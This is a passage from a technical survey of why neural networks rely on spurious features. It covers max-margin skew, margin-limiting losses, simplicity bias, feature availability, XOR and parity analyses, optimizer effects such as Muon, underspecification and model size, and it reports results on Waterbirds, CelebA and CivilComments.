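Networks trained on ordinary data may suffer from both skews at once. To separate the two, the researchers made two copies of 30,000 MNIST images and added a background that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. These 60,000 examples had neither skew. They then duplicated the examples whose background agreed with the label until these outnumbered the rest ten to one, for a total of 330,000. Duplicates don't change the max-margin classifier, so any extra reliance on the background must come from statistical skew.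 For CIFAR-10, they made ten copies of each of 5,000 photographs and added a different coloured line to each copy. They then duplicated examples to expand the set from 50,000 to 455,000, of which about 90% had the line that matched their class.

In both cases, the network trained with duplicates was less accurate when the spurious feature changed in strength or stopped agreeing with the label. This is good evidence that statistical skew affects nonlinear networks too. But the CIFAR-10 network trained without either skew was still not completely robust, and Nagarajan and colleagues suspect further causes specific to neural networks. They proved that linear classifiers don't rely on the spurious feature when both skews are absent, for tasks that meet their five conditions.

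Showing the minority examples more often during training removes statistical skew but has no effect on geometric skew. In the example with hidden animals, training on a thousand copies of each visible minority animal would still give weights of 5/3 and 2/3.

### Fitting the exceptions with noise

A positive weight on the spurious feature doesn't necessarily cause errors. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made this objection in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, giving the example of a linear classifier that used the spurious feature and still reached 100% accuracy in testing. They therefore asked when the spurious feature outweighs the reliable one.

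In their task, each input consists of a background equal to +B or −B, a reliable feature equal to the label, and many random values unrelated to the label. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples, with B = 10 and 298 random values per example. The background agreed with the label in 90% of the training examples and 10% of the test examples. After 50,000 passes through the training data, the classifier got every training example right but fewer than half of the test examples. It was right on about 90% of the test examples whose background agreed with the label and about 30% of those whose background disagreed.

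The reliable feature alone needs a weight of 1, for a squared norm of 1. The background is ten times larger, so a weight of 0.1, with a squared norm of only 0.01, is enough to give the majority group a margin of 1. This leaves the minority examples with a margin of −1. The classifier can correct them by using their random values, which differ between examples and so identify each one. If there are k minority examples and many more random values, d, this adds roughly 4k/d to the squared norm. With 10 minority examples and 300 random values, it adds 0.13, for a total of about 0.14 if we ignore chance similarities between examples. That is much smaller than the squared norm of 1 needed for the reliable feature. The classifier has in effect memorised the exceptions, which does not help with new minority examples because their random values are different.

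Puli and colleagues proved that the background contributes more than the reliable feature to the max-margin classifier, so that Bb > a, with a probability of at least 1 − 1/(3n) under these conditions:

- The number of training examples n is large enough.
- The minority group has fewer than n/10 examples.
- The input has at least C₁ k log(3n) dimensions.
- B is greater than C₂ times the square root of the number of dimensions divided by k.

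C₁ and C₂ are fixed constants. When Bb > a, accuracy on new minority examples is at most 50%. The task meets the five conditions of Nagarajan and colleagues if we count the random values along with the reliable feature, so it is a case of geometric skew. The minority group is easy to fit here because it is small enough to memorise, even if it contains hard cases.

Other researchers had blamed overparameterisation (having more weights than training examples). Puli and colleagues showed that the effect can occur with fewer weights than examples, as it did in their simulation. The theorem does not cover that simulation, because the third condition would require C₁ to be below 0.4 with about 100 minority examples and 300 dimensions, and the proof needs a much larger value. The simulation is separate evidence that the problem also arises in small data sets.

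### Losses that limit the margin

A classifier that uses only the reliable feature gives every example in this task the same margin. Puli and colleagues proved that, when there are more examples than dimensions, no other linear classifier does so. They therefore tested four losses that stop rewarding a margin once it is large enough. The simplest adds a penalty on the size of the output:

log(1 + e^(−m)) + λf(x)².

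With λ = 0.1, this loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.2 and rises beyond it. An earlier paper had introduced it as spectral decoupling, for a different reason. Another loss follows the logistic loss up to a chosen margin, then rises as its mirror image. In the linear task, such losses raised test accuracy from below 50% to 100% within 5,000 passes. A small two-layer network also reached 100% with these losses, but stayed below 50% with the ordinary loss even after 40,000 passes.

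Puli and colleagues then tried the four losses on three standard data sets. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a celebrity's hair is blond, and gender is the spurious feature. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell water birds from land birds, and the spurious feature is the background, which usually matches the type of bird. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic online comments, and mentions of demographic groups are the spurious feature. The table gives worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. The researchers used group labels to choose the models' settings for the first two columns of results, but not for the last two.

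| Data set | ERM | Four losses | ERM, no group labels | Four losses, no group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% | 57.5% | 70.3–76.7% |
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% | 69.1% | 74.5–78.7% |
| CivilComments | 60.1% | 67.8–69.9% | 60.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

All four losses beat ERM on all three data sets. Each figure averages only two runs, and the ERM result for CelebA with group labels varied by more than nine points, so the gains there are less certain than the rest. The models were a ResNet and BERT, a language model from 2018 that is far weaker than current ones. None of the losses brought accuracy near 100%, partly because CelebA contains wrong labels. Limiting the margin therefore reduces reliance on spurious features in real data, but less completely than in the linear task.

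The usual remedy for memorisation, a penalty on large weights, did much less. In a linear task with 800 dimensions it raised accuracy only to about 50%, and stronger penalties made it worse. Nagarajan and colleagues had recommended such a penalty against statistical skew because it speeds up convergence to the max-margin classifier, but faster convergence doesn't help when that classifier itself uses the background.

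ERM's results also depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and on the weight penalty. Its worst-group accuracy on CelebA varied by more than 20 points across combinations of the two. Puli and colleagues suggest that large values make training unstable enough to stop the margins from growing. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* that large learning rates reduce reliance on spurious features across many data sets and types of network. To explain this, they emphasise the confident mistakes that networks trained this way make on minority examples during training. The theorem for linear classifiers can't be used to choose between these explanations because it assumes small steps.

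### From linear classifiers to deep networks

The max-margin result only partly carries over to deep networks. Most of the proofs concern homogeneous networks, in which doubling every weight multiplies the output by a fixed factor. Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024), in *Flavors of Margin*, showed for a family of training methods that a suitably defined margin starts to grow once such a network classifies every training example correctly. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extends the analysis to networks with residual connections, which let a layer's input bypass the layer, provided that the networks are nearly homogeneous and separate the data strongly enough. Consistent with these results, researchers have observed margins growing in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR, according to *Position* (2026). Similarly, in a CIFAR-10 network that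 Soudry and colleagues trained, the error on new images fell from 9.1% to 8.9% between passes 400 and 4,000 through the training data, although the training error was already 0.07% at pass 400.

These proofs guarantee less than the linear theorem. They show that training approaches a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for the widest margin, but solutions other than the best one can satisfy those conditions too. They also measure size by the network's weights, and Soudry and colleagues point out that it is generally unclear what small weights imply about the function a network computes. The evidence that a deep network relies more on the background than on the animal therefore comes from the experiments, not from proofs that it maximises its margin.

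The results also assume that the network can fit every training example. This often holds for classifiers trained on small labelled data sets, but not for language models during pretraining, where the loss stays above zero.

The training method also matters. Developers usually train language models with variants of gradient descent such as Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Rich and the Simple* that, for a linear classifier, Adam can approach a different max-margin solution, the one whose largest single weight is as small as possible. This makes no difference in the example with hidden animals, where the answer is again 5/3 and 2/3. In networks, however, they found that Adam gave better worst-group accuracy than ordinary gradient descent on four benchmarks, including Waterbirds and CelebA. Adam does not solve the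 problem, since Puli and colleagues also used it to train their ERM models on those two data sets. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends the margin results to Adam and a newer method, Muon, again only as far as the first-order conditions.

Both explanations in this literature assume a reliable feature that a linear classifier can use directly, but recognising a cow from pixels takes many layers of computation. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a task in which the label depends on whether two inputs agree, so neither input alone helps predict it. In this task, gradient descent learns the spurious feature first, and that feature later suppresses the reliable one.

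## Does gradient descent learn the simplest feature and neglect the rest?

Telling a car from a truck in a photograph takes more computation than telling a handwritten 0 from a 1. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) used images that each joined an MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class paired a 0 with a car and the other paired a 1 with a truck, so either half of the image was enough to determine the class.

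Four image networks trained on 50,000 of these pictures all learned to classify them perfectly. Shah and colleagues then replaced one half of each test picture with the same half of a randomly chosen picture. The networks did no better than chance when the digits were replaced, but their outputs hardly changed when the photographs were. The photographs were not too difficult for them, since GoogLeNet, one of the four, reached 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs to learn from.

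The digit and the photograph always indicate the same label in this data set, so nothing in the training data showed that relying on the digit was wrong. But all four networks ignored the photograph, although nothing in the data justified ignoring it.

### Counting linear pieces

Shah and colleagues measure the simplicity of a feature by the smallest number of linear pieces a classifier needs to reach the best possible accuracy with that feature alone. For example, if the feature is a single number, and every positive example lies above 0.1 and every negative one below −0.1, one cut-off separates the classes. If the classes alternate in five bands along the number line, a classifier needs four cut-offs.

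In one experiment, each input had 50 features, of which one separated the classes with a single cut-off and the other 49 separated them in five bands. Networks of several types used only the simple feature, even when there were 249 banded ones. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the networks learned the banded ones from the same amount of data and reached 100% accuracy. A boundary that used all the features would have left a much wider margin between the classes than the one the networks found. The networks were also easy to fool. In the data with digits and photographs, the researchers looked for one small change that would mislead a network on most inputs, and 99.3% of that change fell on the digit.

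Shah and colleagues proved a similar result for a network with one hidden layer. The first input equals the label, the second is 0 in one class and either −1 or +1 in the other, and the rest are noise. After a few steps of gradient descent, the weights on the first input are larger than those on the second by a factor that grows roughly as the square root of the number of inputs. This happens because the first steps depend on how each input correlates with the label, and the second input has no correlation with it, since its average is 0 in both classes.

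Another experiment made the simple feature less accurate than the others. In 10% of examples it took a random value between −0.1 and 0.1, so it could predict only 95% of the labels. The other features had seven bands and predicted every label. The networks still used only the simple feature and got 94.0% to 94.9% of new examples right, although they had reached 100% without it. They got 98.4% to 99.9% of the training examples right, which is more than the simple feature allows, so they must have memorised most of the exceptions, much like the linear classifier that Puli and colleagues studied. Trying many combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight penalty did not help.

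This last result is the strongest evidence that simplicity can outweigh accuracy, but it relies on a feature that alternates in seven bands, and few natural features do. Shah and colleagues suggest that spurious features in real data tend to be simple ones. This is hard to check with their measure, because nobody knows how many linear pieces are needed to recognise an object such as a cow. Other researchers measure simplicity by the length of a function's description, which may rank features differently.

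### Availability and predictivity

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, the probability that it indicates the right label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it from the input. Availability depends on more than the number of linear pieces.

They generated a spurious and a reliable feature so that they could vary availability and predictiveness separately. Each feature is a single number whose sign is correlated with the label. They multiplied each number by a chosen factor, its amplification, and spread the result across the network's 100 inputs in a random direction. A larger amplification makes a feature more available but no more predictive.

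The best possible classifier for such data also uses the spurious feature to some extent, so they measured how much more a network relied on it. They defined reliance as how closely a classifier's answers follow the spurious feature minus how closely those answers follow the reliable one. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus that of the best possible classifier, on a scale from −1 to 1.

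When both features predicted 90% of the labels, networks relied more on whichever was more available. When the spurious feature was amplified enough, they relied more on it even if it was less predictive. In one such case, where the spurious feature predicted 85% of the labels and was amplified 64 times as much as the reliable one, this bias grew with the number of layers.

Linear models showed little of this bias. Amplification does not change the best linear classifier for these data, because a smaller weight can cancel it. A larger background misled a linear classifier in the task of Puli and colleagues, but that classifier could separate the training examples perfectly by memorising the exceptions. Here the classes overlap, and the inputs contain nothing else to memorise. Adding one nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce the bias. Hermann and colleagues also derived this contrast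 between linear and nonlinear networks mathematically, using an approximation for very wide two-layer networks.

They also tested a ResNet on pictures of a circle and a square, in which the colour of each shape suggested a label. The network relied too much on the colour of the larger shape, even when the colour of the smaller one predicted the label better. This may help explain why networks use backgrounds, which usually fill more of a photograph than the animal does.

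### How one feature slows the learning of another

Simplicity and availability don't explain why a network fails to learn the reliable feature later in training. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) studied this in *Complexity Matters*, using inputs made of +1s and −1s. The reliable feature is the product of one set of entries and always equals the label. The spurious feature is the product of a smaller set and equals the label in a fraction λ of examples. These products, called parities, are harder to learn when they have more entries, because flipping the sign of any one entry flips the product. With four entries in the spurious feature and ten in the reliable one, the initial gradient is larger for the spurious feature by a factor that grows as the cube of the input's length, so gradient descent learns the spurious feature first.

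Suppose that one part of the network has learned the spurious feature as well as possible, and the rest has learned nothing yet. If λ is 0.95, the network gives a probability of 95% to the label that the spurious feature suggests. This corresponds to an output of log(λ/(1 − λ)), or 2.94. With the logistic loss, each example influences the weights in proportion to the probability that the network still gives to the wrong label:

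- Majority examples make up a share λ of the data, and each has an influence of 1 − λ.
- Minority examples make up a share 1 − λ, and each has an influence of λ.

The two groups therefore each have a total influence of λ(1 − λ). Their effects on the spurious feature cancel, because the label agrees with it in one group and disagrees in the other. Their effects on the reliable feature add up to 2λ(1 − λ). If the spurious feature did not correlate with the label, the network would give each label a probability of 50%, and this sum would be ½. The ratio of 2λ(1 − λ) to ½ is 4λ(1 − λ).

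| Agreement between spurious feature and label (λ) | Speed of learning the reliable feature, relative to no correlation |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.36 |
| 95% | 0.19 |
| 99% | 0.04 |

At 95% agreement, the network initially learns the reliable feature about five times more slowly than it otherwise would. As agreement approaches 100%, this initial speed approaches zero. This fits the results with the digits and photographs. Once a network predicts the label from the digit with near-total confidence, gradient descent barely changes it to use the photograph.

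If there are any exceptions, the formula implies a delay rather than permanent neglect. In the experiments of Qiu and colleagues, a two-layer network that received new examples at every step eventually learned the reliable feature perfectly, even at 99% agreement. When the data were limited, however, slower learning led to worse final performance. Spurious features almost as complex as the reliable one also caused delays.

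The derivation assumes that separate parts of the network learn the two features. Qiu and colleagues observed this in their trained networks, where most neurons specialised in one feature or the other, but they did not prove that the parts stay separate. The factor also describes only the moment when the network has learned the spurious feature and nothing else. The slowdown lessens as the network learns the reliable feature.

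Learning the reliable feature does not erase the spurious one. For λ = 0.95, the best output from the spurious part is 2.94 at first and falls as the reliable part grows more confident. Qiu and colleagues write that it would reach zero in the limit of complete confidence, but their loss formula gives ½ log(λ/(1 − λ)), or 1.47. The weight on the background settles at the same level in the linear task of Nagarajan and colleagues. In the experiments, the network kept the spurious feature when agreement was high but partly lost it when agreement was around 60%.

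Networks sometimes learn the two features at the same time. Qiu and colleagues found this when both features were staircase functions, which combine x₁, x₁x₂, x₁x₂x₃ and so on, so that learning a short product helps with the next one. This matters for methods that train a network briefly and assume that the examples it gets wrong are the minority group. Two such methods identified the minority well in the parity task but poorly in the staircase task.

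### The XOR task, phase by phase

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* analyses a similar competition from the first step of training, without assuming that the network splits into parts. Each input has d values, each of which is +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they are the same, which is the exclusive or (XOR) function. The third value is the spurious feature, which equals the label in the majority group. The other values are random.

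The paper uses λ for the share of minority examples, so a small λ means a strong correlation. Qiu and colleagues use λ for the rate of agreement, so a λ close to 1 means a strong correlation. Here, q stands for the minority share.

The network has one hidden layer of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the inputs by its weights and adds up the results. If the total is positive, the neuron is active and passes it on, and otherwise it outputs zero. An output weight, a, then determines how strongly the neuron raises or lowers the final answer. Four neurons are enough for XOR, because the label equals

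½(|x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|),

and two neurons can compute each absolute value.

The proof divides each neuron's input weights into four components. The signal component is the combination of the first two weights that helps the neuron compute XOR, and the opposing component is the combination that does the reverse. The spurious component is the weight on the third value, w₃. The last component contains the weights on the random values. All four components start small, and the learning rate is η.

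**Phase Ia** takes only about √(log d / d) / η steps. During this time, w₃ takes the same sign as the output weight a in every neuron. A neuron with a positive output weight raises the answer when it is active, so it is more useful if it is active when the third value is +1. If w₃ starts with the opposite sign, it passes through zero.

**Phase Ib** takes about (log log d)/η steps. If θ is the initial size of a neuron's weights, the components grow at each step by roughly these amounts:

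- Spurious: η(|w₃| + θ)
- Signal: at most η(|w_sig| + θ/√d), where the last term also includes some powers of log d

Both components grow geometrically, but the constant term is about √d times smaller for the signal. The third value correlates with the label on its own. The first two help only when they determine whether a neuron is active. While the signal component is small, the random values nearly always determine this instead. By the end of this phase, the spurious component is much larger than the other three, and the network's answer almost always matches the third value.

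**Phase II** takes up most of the training. Majority examples now have a margin of about γ and minority examples about −γ, where γ is half the average of w₃² over the neurons. The spurious component changes at each step by about

ηw₃ (1 − q − 1/(1 + e^(−γ))).

The expression in brackets is close to ½ − q when γ is small and close to e^(−γ) − q when γ is large. Growth therefore slows but continues as long as the minority share q is smaller than e^(−γ). The growth of the signal component also shrinks in proportion to e^(−γ), apart from a very small constant term. The majority examples now have little influence because the network already classifies them correctly, and the minority examples are too rare to compensate.

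The theorem covers roughly the first (log d)/η steps, which would be about enough to learn XOR if there were no spurious feature. With probability close to 1, accuracy is then at least 1 − d^(−C) on the majority group and at most d^(−C) on the minority group, where C is a positive constant. As d grows, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority group and to 0 on the minority group.

The theorem's main limit is that the minority share q must vanish as d grows. By the end of Phase II, γ is about log log d, so e^(−γ) is about 1/log d, and q must be much smaller than that. The theorem therefore does not cover data in which a fixed 5% of the animals stand on the wrong background. It also does not cover longer training.

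With a fixed minority share, w₃ eventually grows so large that the expression in brackets becomes negative. Then w₃ shrinks, and the signal component can grow. In simulations with 100 inputs, several neurons began to learn XOR around step 500. When the minority share was large enough, the network learned to classify both groups perfectly. Other neurons kept the spurious feature, as Qiu and colleagues had observed.

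The paper calls this evidence preliminary and supports it with a simplified model of a single neuron. In that model, the signal component grows at a rate of 2q(1 − q) log((1 − q)/q) per unit of time, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate η. The rate contains the factor q(1 − q) that Qiu and colleagues found, which stays the same if q and 1 − q are swapped. If the signal component starts at 0.01 and η is 0.05, it overtakes the spurious component after about 370 steps for a minority share of 5%, 1,200 steps for 1% and 8,100 steps for 0.1%.

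### Muon and ordinary gradient descent

These analyses all concern ordinary gradient descent, but other training methods can learn features in a different order. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with Muon, which developers have used to train DeepSeek-V4 and other language models.

Any weight matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each of which responds to one direction in the input. A pattern's strength is called its singular value. Each update to the weights is also a matrix, and the optimizer Muon adjusts it so that all its patterns have roughly the same strength. In networks without nonlinear functions, ordinary gradient descent that starts from small weights learns the patterns in the data in order, from strongest to weakest. A simplified version of Muon learns them all at once and at the same speed.

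To test this on a nonlinear network, Dragutinović and colleagues added one bright pixel to each MNIST image, whose position identified the digit. They then tested the networks on images whose pixel indicated a different digit. The network trained with ordinary gradient descent followed the digit more often than the pixel, while the network trained with Muon followed the pixel more often. On images without the pixel, ordinary gradient descent reached a higher peak accuracy. But when the researchers made the pixel brighter, Muon did better.

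The pixel is the simpler feature by Shah and colleagues' measure, because a linear classifier can predict the label from it without error. But networks trained with ordinary gradient descent relied more on the digit when the pixel was faint. This fits the idea of availability better than the claim that gradient descent always favours the simplest feature. Comparing peak accuracies has a practical limitation, because finding the best moment to stop training requires test images without the pixel.

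Learning one pattern at a time can also help a network find structure that different parts of the data share. In another task, a network had to map the numbers 1 to 4 to fixed outputs. The numbers came from seven sources, each with its own code, and the answers went to seven destinations. Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations of source and destination. With ordinary gradient descent, the network also answered correctly on the combinations it had never seen. With the simplified version of Muon, it fitted the training data equally well but failed on most of the other combinations. Its middle layer then contained many more patterns than the four the task requires, which suggests it memorised the combinations separately.

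### Large learning rates

Barsbey and colleagues tested large learning rates on data sets that included a ten-class version of the digit-and-photograph data. The photograph determined the label, and the digit matched the label in all but 10% of the training images. Larger learning rates made networks more accurate on test images in which the digit and photograph were unrelated.

They explain this by how fast the network's outputs grow. In the calculation for 95% agreement, the majority and minority examples have equal influence when the output is 2.94. If large steps push the output to 6, the network is far too confident in the spurious feature, and the minority examples together have about 21 times as much influence as the majority. The next steps reduce the weights on the spurious feature.

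This explanation depends on examples that contradict the spurious feature, and Shah and colleagues' original data contain none. It may also explain why adjusting the learning rate did not help in their experiment with the less accurate simple feature. The value of that feature was close to zero in the exceptions, so a network that used it would probably have made low-confidence predictions for them.

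### Forcing a network to use the photographs

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, found a way to make networks use the photographs even though the digit always gives the correct label. He trained a small four-layer network and identified the three strongest directions in each weight matrix. He then trained a new network on the same data but prevented its weights from using those directions. He repeated this many times, blocking three more directions in each matrix after every round.

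Yunis tested which half of the picture a network used by swapping either the digits or the photographs between the two classes. In the first round, swapping the digits caused errors in almost 100% of cases and swapping the photographs made no difference, which confirms the original finding for ordinary training. In later rounds, swapping the photographs caused errors in more than 60% of cases, so the networks had come to rely on them. These networks also made more errors on ordinary test pictures, because this task is harder. Training with Muon instead did not get networks to use the photographs.

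These tests measure what affects a network's answer, but a network may also contain information that doesn't affect it. Yunis therefore trained a linear classifier to tell cars from trucks using the values computed in the networks' middle layers. The classifier was right 65.1% of the time for networks from early rounds and 69.3% for those from late rounds, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. Yunis warns that both figures are probably too high, because the classifier was large enough to learn much of the task itself. The figure for late rounds also varied by about four points, so the difference is weaker evidence than the results from the exchanged pictures.

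The method did not work as well in larger image networks. Yunis trained groups of ten networks and measured how useful each group's combined features were for a related task with new data. Groups trained with blocked directions reached 30.4%, while groups that differed only in their random starting weights reached 29.8%. The networks within a group were also about as similar to one another with blocking as without it. Yunis thinks the larger networks probably learned the same features again in a rearranged form, which blocking directions in the weights does not prevent.

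## Does the huge number of possible solutions hide the causal one?

Without hidden common causes or loops, two variables allow three causal graphs: an arrow one way, an arrow the other way, or no arrow. Three variables allow 25 graphs, four allow 543, five allow 29,281 and ten allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸. The number of possible functions grows even faster. A rule that turns n yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no answer must give an answer for each of the 2ⁿ combinations of inputs, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ such rules. There are 16 rules for two inputs and about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ for ten.

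Large networks can represent a great many useless functions. In a 2016 experiment that Wilson discusses, Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in CIFAR-10 with random ones, and networks still fitted the training set perfectly. A network this flexible can also fit the correct labels in many ways, few of which capture causes. If training picked one of them at random, it would almost never pick the causal one.

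This argument assumes that most of the candidate solutions fit the data, and that training is about equally likely to produce any of those that do.

### What more data can rule out

Passive records rule out most causal graphs fairly easily. The 29,281 graphs for five variables form 8,782 groups of Markov equivalent graphs, with an average of 3.3 graphs per group. For ten variables, the average is 3.7. If no effects cancel out and there are no hidden common causes, enough records will identify the right group. Some groups are much larger than average. For example, the five-variable graphs that connect every pair of variables form a group of 120. But the main obstacle is choosing the right graph within a group, a problem that arises even with two variables, as in the example of exercise and mood.

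The same is true of functions. Suppose that every training picture shows either a cow on grass or a camel on sand. There are two yes-or-no features, cow shape and grass, and they always agree. Four rules fit the pictures:

| Cow shape | Grass | Shape alone | Grass alone | Shape and grass | Shape or grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | cow | cow | cow | cow |
| no | no | camel | camel | camel | camel |
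| yes | no | cow | camel | camel | cow |
| no | yes | camel | cow | camel | cow |

The number of rules that fit the data depends on which combinations of features occur in training, not on how many pictures there are of each. Here, the training pictures cover only the first two rows, and a million more of the same two kinds would not exclude any of the four rules. Adding one picture of a cow on sand would exclude two of them, and adding one of a camel on grass would then leave only "shape alone". If three features always agree in training, 64 rules fit the data, and if five do, about a billion fit.

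### A guarantee for data of the same kind

A standard result in statistics explains why a large hypothesis space need not prevent good predictions. Take one function, fixed in advance, and n random examples. The probability that its error rate on these examples is more than ε below its true error rate is at most e^(−2nε²). If there are |H| functions, the probability that this happens to at least one of them is at most |H| times as large. Setting this product equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the space satisfies

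true error ≤ training error + √((ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

Suppose a method picks one of 29,281 prediction rules, and we want 99% certainty that its true error is at most five percentage points above its training error. About 3,000 training examples are enough. For 4.2 × 10¹⁸ rules, about 9,500 are enough, because this number grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules.

The true error in this formula is the error on new examples from the same distribution as the training examples. In the cow example, all four rules have zero training error, and their true error is also zero as long as shape and grass still occur together. The guarantee therefore holds for the grass rule as well as the shape rule, but it does not cover a distribution shift, such as a test set with cows on sand.

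### Equal scores, different models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, looked for this problem in practical systems. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on new data like the training data but may behave differently elsewhere. They distinguish this from cases where a spurious feature improves predictions in training. In those cases, two models trained in the same way should share the same defect, whereas models from an underspecified procedure may have different ones.

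The simplest example given by D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic model with two unknowns: β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D, the number of days they remain infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, so the early data can be used to estimate only this difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 5 and β = 0.15 with D = 20 both give growth of 0.1 per day. But under the standard equations, about 6% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 30% in the second. In their simulations, the value of D at which gradient descent started determined the forecast, and some forecasts of the peak differed by orders of magnitude.

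To test image networks, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million other images. They measured accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, on strongly distorted versions, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

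| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet copies differed over 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. Their scores on ordinary pictures did little to predict which copies would perform best on distorted ones. On ObjectNet, two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers for 51% of the pictures on average, compared with 25% for ordinary pictures of the same kinds of objects.

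Random choices during training explain the spread between copies, but not the low average. With a standard deviation of 2.4 points, nearly all the ResNet copies must have scored between about 15% and 25% on pixelated pictures. The BiT result shows that these pictures contain enough information for a much higher score. If training picked evenly among all the functions that fit the training data, it would be odd for all 50 copies to do about equally badly. Their similar scores suggest that the copies share a bias.

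Another of their examples bears more directly on the difference between causes and correlates. People usually inherit neighbouring genetic variants together, so a variant that affects a trait predicts it about as well as neighbours that have no effect on it. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models to predict pressure inside the eye, each using a different set of variants to represent the clusters of related ones. The models did about equally well on British test subjects, but their performance varied far more on people from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between the two results was only 0.135, so choosing the model that did best on the British subjects would have helped little with the others.

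They found similar differences in language models. They pretrained five copies of BERT-large, a version of the older model BERT with 340 million weights, and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The 100 models' ratings correlated about equally well with human judgements (0.87 to 0.90). The researchers then measured how much closer each model rated sentences such as "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking", using a range of professions. The correlation between this gap and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models. How much a model relied on gender stereotypes therefore depended partly on the random seed.

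### Do larger networks make it worse?

A larger network can represent more functions, so if the number of possible solutions were the main obstacle, larger networks should rely more on spurious features. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found a case where this happens. They trained ResNets of different widths to recognise blond hair in CelebA, and gave more weight to examples from small groups, such as blond men, so that all groups counted equally in the loss. The narrowest network got 25.6% of the worst group wrong. Wide networks that fitted every training example got over 60% of it wrong, although their average error over all groups was lower. On Waterbirds, the worst-group error was 26.6% for a model with 90 features and at least 42.4% for models large enough to fit all the training examples.

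Sagawa and colleagues explain this by how much memorisation each solution requires. A small model cannot memorise the minority examples, and errors on them raise the loss sharply because they have extra weight, so it does best by using the reliable feature. A large model, like the linear classifier that Puli and colleagues studied, can memorise the exceptions, and training favours solutions that require less memorisation.

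Suppose 300 of 3,000 pictures show an animal on the wrong background. The background is always easy to recognise, but the animal's shape is noisy and indicates the right label only 84% of the time. A model that uses the background has to memorise the 300 exceptions, while one that uses the shape has to memorise about 480 pictures. If half the pictures had the wrong background, the background model would have to memorise 1,500 and the shape model still about 480. In simulations with groups of equal size, larger models did do better on the worst group.

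Sagawa and colleagues proved this for linear classifiers with many random inputs. The smallest squared norm for a classifier that ignores the reliable feature grows at most in proportion to the number of minority examples, while for one that ignores the spurious feature it grows at least in proportion to the total number of examples. The max-margin classifier gets at least two thirds of the worst group wrong when the minority share is at most 1 in 2,001, the spurious feature has very little noise and some further conditions hold.

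They then discarded pictures from the bigger groups until all groups were the same size, which left 3.4% of CelebA. A large network trained on this remainder had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best network trained on everything with extra weights. Their average errors were 11.1% and 11.3%. Discarding data can only increase the number of functions that fit, so the number of solutions can't explain this improvement. But removing majority examples reduces how much a model has to memorise if it uses the reliable feature.

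Later work limits the original finding. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) trained image and language networks of many sizes with ordinary ERM, which gives small groups no extra weight. Larger networks did no worse on the worst group. Among networks pretrained on other data, larger ones did better on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. On CelebA, size made little difference. These results are consistent with those of Sagawa and colleagues, who also found that ERM without the extra weights did badly at every size. In their experiments, larger models did worse when extra weights had enabled small models to do well.

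*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) supports the account of memorisation. It traced the effects of individual neurons and found that a small share of them strongly affected accuracy on minority examples but had much less effect on accuracy on majority examples.

### Which functions do networks favour?

The standard guarantee treats all functions alike. In a weighted version, we choose a weight P(h) for each function h before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and replace ln |H| in the formula with ln(1/P(h)). Equal weights of 1/|H| give the original formula. The hypothesis space can be infinite if the weights are unequal, because the guarantee for each function depends on its own weight, not on the number of functions.

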